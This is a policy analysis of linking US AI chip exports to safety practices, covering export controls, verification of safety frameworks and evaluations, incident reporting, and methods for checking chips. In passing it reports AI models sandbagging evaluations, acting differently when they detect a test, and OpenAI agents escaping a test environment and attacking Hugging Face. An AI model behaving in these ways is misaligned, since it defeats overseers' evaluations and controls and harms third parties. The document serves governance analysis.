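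A company competing for customers cares how its model compares with its rivals' models. If algorithms improve for everyone, it still wants more chips than its rivals, and B − A may hardly change. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous when better models exist, and each year more developers can train one with chips they already own. Washington could therefore keep its influence over ambitious buyers while a growing number of risky models are not covered by any licence.

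Thresholds would have to fall to keep up. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, says a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models, and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June. At a sixfold rate, a threshold of 10²⁵ would be as lax by the spring of 2028 as 10²⁶ is now. Officials faced the same problem with supercomputers but raised the threshold, to avoid restricting ordinary machines.

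### Would Washington cut a buyer off?

The Megaspeed case gives the best recent evidence about s. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, seventeen months later. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and that the listing stalled for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted action. Commerce acted only after the press reported Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

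US officials suspected Megaspeed of sending chips to China, which both parties in Congress consider a serious threat. A Malaysian operator whose customer had skipped an evaluation would worry Washington much less, and the same kind of suppliers would speak up for it.

Those suppliers have political allies. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that President Trump called Huang twice during Huang's brief absence from the top job in November, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. The government also has a financial stake through its tariff on H200s bound for China.

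Frequent policy changes also weaken the threat. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls Washington's recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial". The administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and loosened restrictions on sales of the H200 while Congress was trying to tighten controls. A buyer may conclude that it could lose its chips even if it complies, which makes complying less worthwhile. If it puts that chance at one in four, the expected loss from pretending to comply, in the second row of the first table, falls from 22.4 to 16.8, and pretending becomes the better choice again.

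Some evidence points the other way. In June the Commerce Department showed it would cut foreigners off over weak safeguards by restricting Anthropic's newest models, though it ended the order after 18 days. The November rule did tighten controls. McGuire expects Congress to pass three export control measures by the end of the year, one of which would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H200, out of China for at least 18 months. A statutory ban is more credible than one that depends on the president's discretion. Nanos and colleagues also think the old, looser arrangement is gone for good.

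These measures make a threat to cut off chips over diversion more believable, but they do little to make the same threat over safety believable, because no published US rule cuts off a chip buyer for failing to test a model.

### China's rival offer

China is also competing for the support of governments whose cooperation a safety condition would need. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) lists China's 2023 governance initiative, its 2024 plan to help other countries build AI skills, and its 2025 global action plan. The language about inclusion and development in these initiatives appeals to poorer countries. Xi Jinping went further in July 2026 and launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026).

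Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's engagement may have been mostly symbolic. Nothing in these plans would give Malaysia a large supply of Ascend chips, so A stays about the same for a developer that wants to train frontier models. A ministry that mainly wants training, cheap models and a say in decisions gets more from the offer. Cheap Chinese open-weight models already let it use AI without a US supplier.

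The offer also affects s. If Washington cut off a Southeast Asian government for weak safety rules, Beijing could welcome it immediately. US officials, knowing this beforehand, might prefer to overlook the lapse, much as an earlier administration did with Pakistan's enrichment plant. Washington has responded by drafting a letter to tell partners to choose a side. In August, only Kazakhstan belonged to both camps.

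Wong and Fedasiuk describe a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that tests, among other things, how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial claims. A government that adopted rules of this kind could truthfully say it had an AI safety regime even if its developers had never tested whether their models would help with weapons. That might satisfy a US licence condition that asked only for a national safety law.

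### Selling, restricting and bargaining

Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, argued that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, provided Americans get the most advanced chips first. People on this side of the debate believe tighter controls would speed China's move to self-reliance and waste the chance to keep it dependent. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, would also export widely, but not to China.

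Their case has some force in the model. Customers that buy Nvidia chips do not help fund Huawei's next generation, so wide sales could keep A low for longer. But a supplier that will sell regardless has set s at zero. It can hope that buyers will adopt good practices, and some will, but a condition would not give them any more reason to.

Supporters of sales restrictions, including McGuire and Anthropic, think the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power, because AI may soon be able to build its own successors. Rhodium Group describes another argument from this camp, that if such AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing down US companies, the United States can accept a slowdown only if China slows down too.

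Rhodium Group estimates that if Washington stopped smuggling and unregulated renting and withdrew the H200 licences, the computing power installed in the United States in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese firms could use, instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 17, depending mostly on how fast China expands its own chip production. There are signs that controls are already holding back Chinese AI. According to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of the controls.

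Denying chips does not by itself make anyone test a model, because a Chinese developer that gets no chips regardless of its behavior has nothing to gain from an evaluation. At most, restriction makes a later offer of chips in exchange for testing worth more.

Belfield and O'Keefe want to trade chips for regulation with third countries. Bargaining with China has so far been about trade. Rhodium Group looked at one version in which Trump lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large US cloud companies. The US advantage would then fall from a peak of sevenfold in 2027 to between three- and fivefold by 2030. That version has no safety terms, but Chinese developers would be using machines that a US company could switch off. Washington has no comparable control over chips inside China.

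Chatham House doubts that chips are the best leverage, since algorithms, smuggling and a growing grey market all weaken it. It would spread controls across training thresholds, checks on cloud customers, and limits on what people can ask frontier models to do. Allies would have to run these controls together, but Chatham House warns that partners have reason to be careful about depending on a supplier as unpredictable as Washington.

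Rhodium Group thinks the United States will most likely not commit to either path, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence inside the White House. A foreign company deciding whether to hire evaluators or a consultant would have to guess which policy will be in force when it places its next chip order.

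## Could an outsider tell whether the practices were carried out?

In the model of the buyer's choice, a buyer whose alternative was worth 30 stopped pretending to comply once the supplier had about a 64 percent chance of catching it. Whether an inspector could reach that detection rate depends on the practice being checked.

### Reading a framework

Anyone can check that a developer has published a safety framework, but it is much harder to tell whether it commits the company to anything.

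*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A developer that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so developers could improve a lot without inventing anything new.

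Vague wording is much of the problem. Most of the companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate". They described the risk they would tolerate with words like "severe" but didn't say how they would measure it. Nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. Some companies had also weakened their commitments between versions. Unless companies publish a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision was sensible or an attempt to back out of a commitment.

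G42, an Emirati company that published its framework a few weeks after the Diffusion Rule, scored 25 percent on having an executive in charge of risk, because it mentioned a similar role without describing it. The median score was zero.

These scores measure only what companies wrote, and a developer may do less than its framework promises, or more. Better evidence would be a dated record of a decision that shows which test result the managers saw, which threshold it crossed, and what they postponed or paid for as a result. Companies keep such records to themselves, so an inspector would need a legal right to see them. The specimen licence condition for the Malaysian order would not give inspectors that right, since it only requires the operator to keep a signed statement from the evaluator.

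### Missed promises

Outsiders have caught developers out mainly when a promise had a date or a named product attached.

In 2025 several companies published their safety reports late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and a short safety report about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework and released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, then published both documents in August.

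California's SB 53 has made such promises binding since January 2026. OpenAI published its framework under the law in May, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

In September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had rated the models under an older internal policy, which put Astra in the highest category for hacking but did not cover loss of control. The company said it was confident that it complied with the law. Outsiders could not tell whether it had assigned the tiers and kept them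 private.

The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had committed to something specific. A company whose framework said that it would assess loss of control "as appropriate" could have released the same models with the same reports and faced no complaint. A law that punishes developers for breaking their own rules therefore gives them a reason to write vague ones. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation is also small for a company of OpenAI's size, and Stelling and colleagues add that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A licence condition could avoid this vagueness by specifying what the framework must contain, as the specimen condition does by requiring it to state which test results would stop a release.

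These episodes came to light because journalists and campaigners were watching the world's most famous AI companies. Few journalists or campaigners would notice if a Malaysian start-up missed a deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that even for the leading companies, outside assessment of compliance remains limited and no standardised external audits exist. It also cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

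### Weak tests and wrong models

An evaluation leaves more evidence than a framework does, but an honest one can still be nearly worthless.

Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of server in 5 percent of its attempts. Evaluators who let it try ten times have a 60 percent chance of seeing no success, in which case they would truthfully report that it failed. With a hundred attempts, that chance falls to 0.6 percent. Evaluators who ran either test could sign the same statement that they had tested the model for hacking. The result also depends on how skilfully evaluators prompt the model and what tools they give it, and criminals may put in more effort than a hurried evaluator.

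A developer can also submit a different model from the one it sells. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation in a public ranking of chatbots, where it came second, while the version that people could download ranked far lower. The ranking measured popularity, but the same substitution would work in a safety test. An evaluator can guard against it by computing a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The data-centre operator could then check that the model running on its chips has the same code. However, developers often update their models for harmless reasons, and each update changes the code, so the condition would have to specify which updates need a new test. A developer could also still run an untested model in another data centre.

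The model itself may behave differently during tests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that about 13 percent of the transcripts from one automated audit included a remark by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it might be in a test. A dishonest developer could also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes making evaluations withstand this as a very difficult open problem.

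A genuine record would include a test plan written before the results came in, the hash, the number of attempts, the tools, the hours spent and the full transcripts. The transcripts are the most useful part because another evaluator can read a sample and see how hard the first one tried. Thousands of consistent transcripts are also harder to fake than a summary, which a consultant can write in a day, though capable language models have made faking them easier. Unwelcome results add credibility too, because a company has little reason to fake a test that delayed its own product.

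Evaluations can themselves be dangerous, because evaluators often test models with their safeguards removed. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company tested models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, despite knowing they were dangerous. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, a licence condition that requires testing should also cover how the developer isolates the model, since a start-up in Kuala Lumpur is unlikely to build a safer test environment than OpenAI did.

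### What silence means

A developer with an empty incident record may be careful, may be hiding incidents, or may have failed to notice them. The Hugging Face attack shows that an incident can go unnoticed or unreported even at a leading company with a legal duty to report.

According to the National Law Review, SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. Other triggers include unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold. The state's records therefore did not have to include an attack by hundreds of autonomous agents on another company.

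*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to strengthen the law. On 18 November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

The attorney general alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and that it had missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped. A company with a duty to report incidents can't report those it hasn't noticed. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details about all the incidents it knew of.

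That admission is now part of the case against the company. Other developers may decide it is safer to count fewer incidents, which is a drawback of using disclosures as evidence. California tries to limit this problem by letting developers report incidents confidentially. Under SB 53, developers also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally, and Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center accepts these summaries confidentially too. Confidentiality probably brings in more reports, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether a company sent any.

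Victims and staff are a useful check on what a company reports. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the law requires the state to let the public report incidents too. A Malaysian authority could do the same, and could also take reports from data-centre operators, who may notice strange network traffic before their customers do. Such reports have mattered in nuclear monitoring, where it took an informant to expose Taiwan's return to reprocessing.

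Regulators could also learn from an absence of incident reports if they knew how often incidents normally happen. If developers of a certain size averaged two reportable incidents a year, about one in seven would report none in a given year by chance. Only about one in 400 would report none for three years running, so an inspector would have good reason to visit a company with such a record. Nobody has a reliable average yet, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes building up this kind of evidence as a main purpose of the law, and says California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

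A believable record would contain many small failures and near misses, each with a date, a cause and a repair. A developer that has logged forty minor problems and one serious one is probably looking for problems, while a developer with an empty log may not be.

### Ten ways to check chips

Officials have better tools for checking hardware than for checking practices. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods that BIS could start using within about a year, and rates how hard each would be to evade and how much access it needs.

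| Question | Method | Effectiveness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Export documents | Low | Low |
| | On-site inspections | High | High |
| | Fixed video cameras | Medium | Some, for setup |
| | Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Medium | Some |
| | Random requests to return a chip | High | Some |
| | Timing a chip's replies to a server | High | Low |
| Who has them? | Stricter customer checks by sellers | Medium | Low |
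| | Audits of those checks | Medium | Low |
| What are they for? | Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Low | Low |
| | Audits of computing power sold to each customer | Medium | Some |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and nobody has tested most of the methods against determined cheats.

Timing a chip's replies can show roughly where it is, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip was not in China, whose nearest territory is nearly twice as far away. The method would cost less than $1 million to develop, and the servers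 would cost up to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a rough version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The method doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and someone could defeat it by taking over a server or routing signals over unusually fast private links.

Random return requests would work as spot checks. BIS would name a few serial numbers, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or a similar office. If the Malaysian company had secretly sold 200 of its 1,000 H200s, a request for ten chips would include at least one missing chip about nine times in ten. The burden is small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year.

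On-site inspectors are harder to fool, but it happens. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors say the men set up dummy servers with the right labels and serial numbers to deceive inspectors, and that one of them posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes an earlier case in which a smuggler installed 2,400 real chips in a Malaysian data centre for inspectors to see, then shipped them to China.

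### From chips to models

None of the ten methods shows whether a developer tested a model. The timing method reveals nothing about how a chip is being used, which CNAS, a Washington think tank, presents as an advantage because it protects the customer's privacy. For the same reason, the method cannot help enforce a safety condition. BIS could know where all 1,000 H200s were to the nearest few hundred kilometres, every day for four years, without knowing whether the model trained on them had ever been tested. The post-shipment checks on supercomputers had the same limit.

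The audit of computing power comes closest to being useful. An auditor takes the provider's billing records and works out, for each customer:

operations = peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

A customer that used all 1,000 H200s for 90 days at 35 percent of their peak speed of 989.5 teraFLOPS would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, it would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 11 months. Such an audit could identify the developers that owe an evaluation under the specimen condition. A developer could evade it by splitting the work between several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to catch fraud.

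Regulators mostly take developers' word for how much computing they have used. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical way to check. Software can identify AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but only in cooperative conditions, and no one has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters were designed for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to matter.

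Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design that would verify the evaluation itself. Chipmakers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. That processor could certify that a particular model had taken a particular test, without revealing the model or its answers to the regulator. It could even stop training if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. If this worked, inspectors would no longer have to trust the developer about which model it had tested or whether the test had happened. Models trained to underperform would still be a problem, and the design would not help with the H200s already on sale.

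### Grading laws and results separately

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an anti-money-laundering body, already inspects whole countries and measures the gap between their rules and their practice by giving each country two sets of grades. The FATF inspired part of the proposal by Trager and colleagues.

The first set covers 40 recommendations and measures whether the country has the right laws and institutions. The second covers 11 outcomes and measures whether those laws and institutions work. A country can get top marks on the first set and the lowest marks on the second. Assessors, mostly officials from other countries, read the laws and then spend about two weeks in the country. They ask how many launderers the police have investigated, how many the courts have convicted, how much money the state has seized, and whether the banks understand the risks they face.

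The gap between compliance on paper and actual results can be very large. In 2022, 76 percent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations on paper. That year the FATF reported that 52 percent had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 percent were achieving results. Grading only the laws would have greatly overstated how many countries could trace the owners of shell companies. Chip smugglers also use shell companies, so the failure to trace owners weakens export controls too.

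The FATF started a new round of assessments in 2024 that gives more weight to results, beginning with Belgium and Malaysia. The round will take about six years, so new worldwide figures won't be available for some time.

A similar assessment of AI safety would have exposed Arvenia, the imaginary country that passed a licensing law and then let a favoured company ignore it. The assessors would have given the law a high grade, then asked how many training runs the regulator had examined, how many it had delayed, how many incidents it had investigated and what it had done about them. A regulator that had approved every run and investigated nothing might have been lucky enough to have no problems to find, but it would have had to explain that record.

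Assessors use judgement to grade results, and officials can prepare for a visit they know is coming. Money laundering is also easier to assess than AI safety, because the police and courts produce figures that assessors can compare between countries. Most countries have no recorded AI incidents and only a handful of developers, so an assessor would have to judge a system from one or two cases.

### Who would inspect

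Every candidate for the job lacks something:

| Inspector | Strength | Weakness | What the buyer must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker or exporter | Knows the hardware and can stop deliveries | Wants to keep selling, and cannot easily judge a rival's model | Visits to the data centre |
| BIS | Can refuse or revoke licences | Too few staff, and little experience of testing models | Visits and access to records |
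| AI safety institute | Has tested leading models before release | No right of access abroad | Access to an unreleased model |
| Private auditor | Can hire as demand grows | May depend on the developer's fees | Access to trade secrets under contract |
| International body | Other governments may accept it more readily | Does not exist yet | Inspectors under an international agreement |

BIS already struggles to verify chips. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would leave it with too few resources for its duties. They would give much of the work to exporters and to private auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists. Chipmakers can do some of this work well, as when Nvidia's own inspections led it to stop selling to Megaspeed. But Nvidia has a commercial reason to accept a superficial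 evaluation from a good customer, and a foreign developer would have an obvious reason to object to showing an unreleased model to a company that also develops AI models.

A developer that chooses and pays a private evaluator can switch to another after a bad result. The Federation of American Scientists prefers that federally funded research centres evaluate US models, partly because the centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not need developers' money. In the Malaysian developer's case, the exporter or the operator could pay into a common fund, and BIS or the Malaysian government could pick the evaluator from a list.

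Avellar and Grunewald mention that G42 is developing its own scheme to show what its computing power is used for, and that the scheme is intended for data centres across Pax Silica, the US-led group of countries working on AI supply chains. Buyers will probably accept rules written by another buyer more readily than rules from Washington. But the company with the most to gain from US chips would be designing the test of its own conduct, so someone else would need to audit the scheme.

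AI safety institutes have the best testers, but few governments have an experienced one, and a Malaysian company might see a British or American institute as an arm of a foreign state. A joint test with local officials would ease that concern and train the people who would later do the testing. An international body could do the same on a larger scale. Trager and colleagues proposed monitoring as a service for countries in this position.

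Better evidence requires more intrusive checks. To check where chips are, a server in Kuala Lumpur can time their replies, and most developers renting them would never notice. To find out whether a company had trained its model to underperform, an evaluator would need the weights, the training records and several weeks with the company's engineers. A start-up that had tested its model properly might still reasonably refuse to give a foreign inspector that much access.
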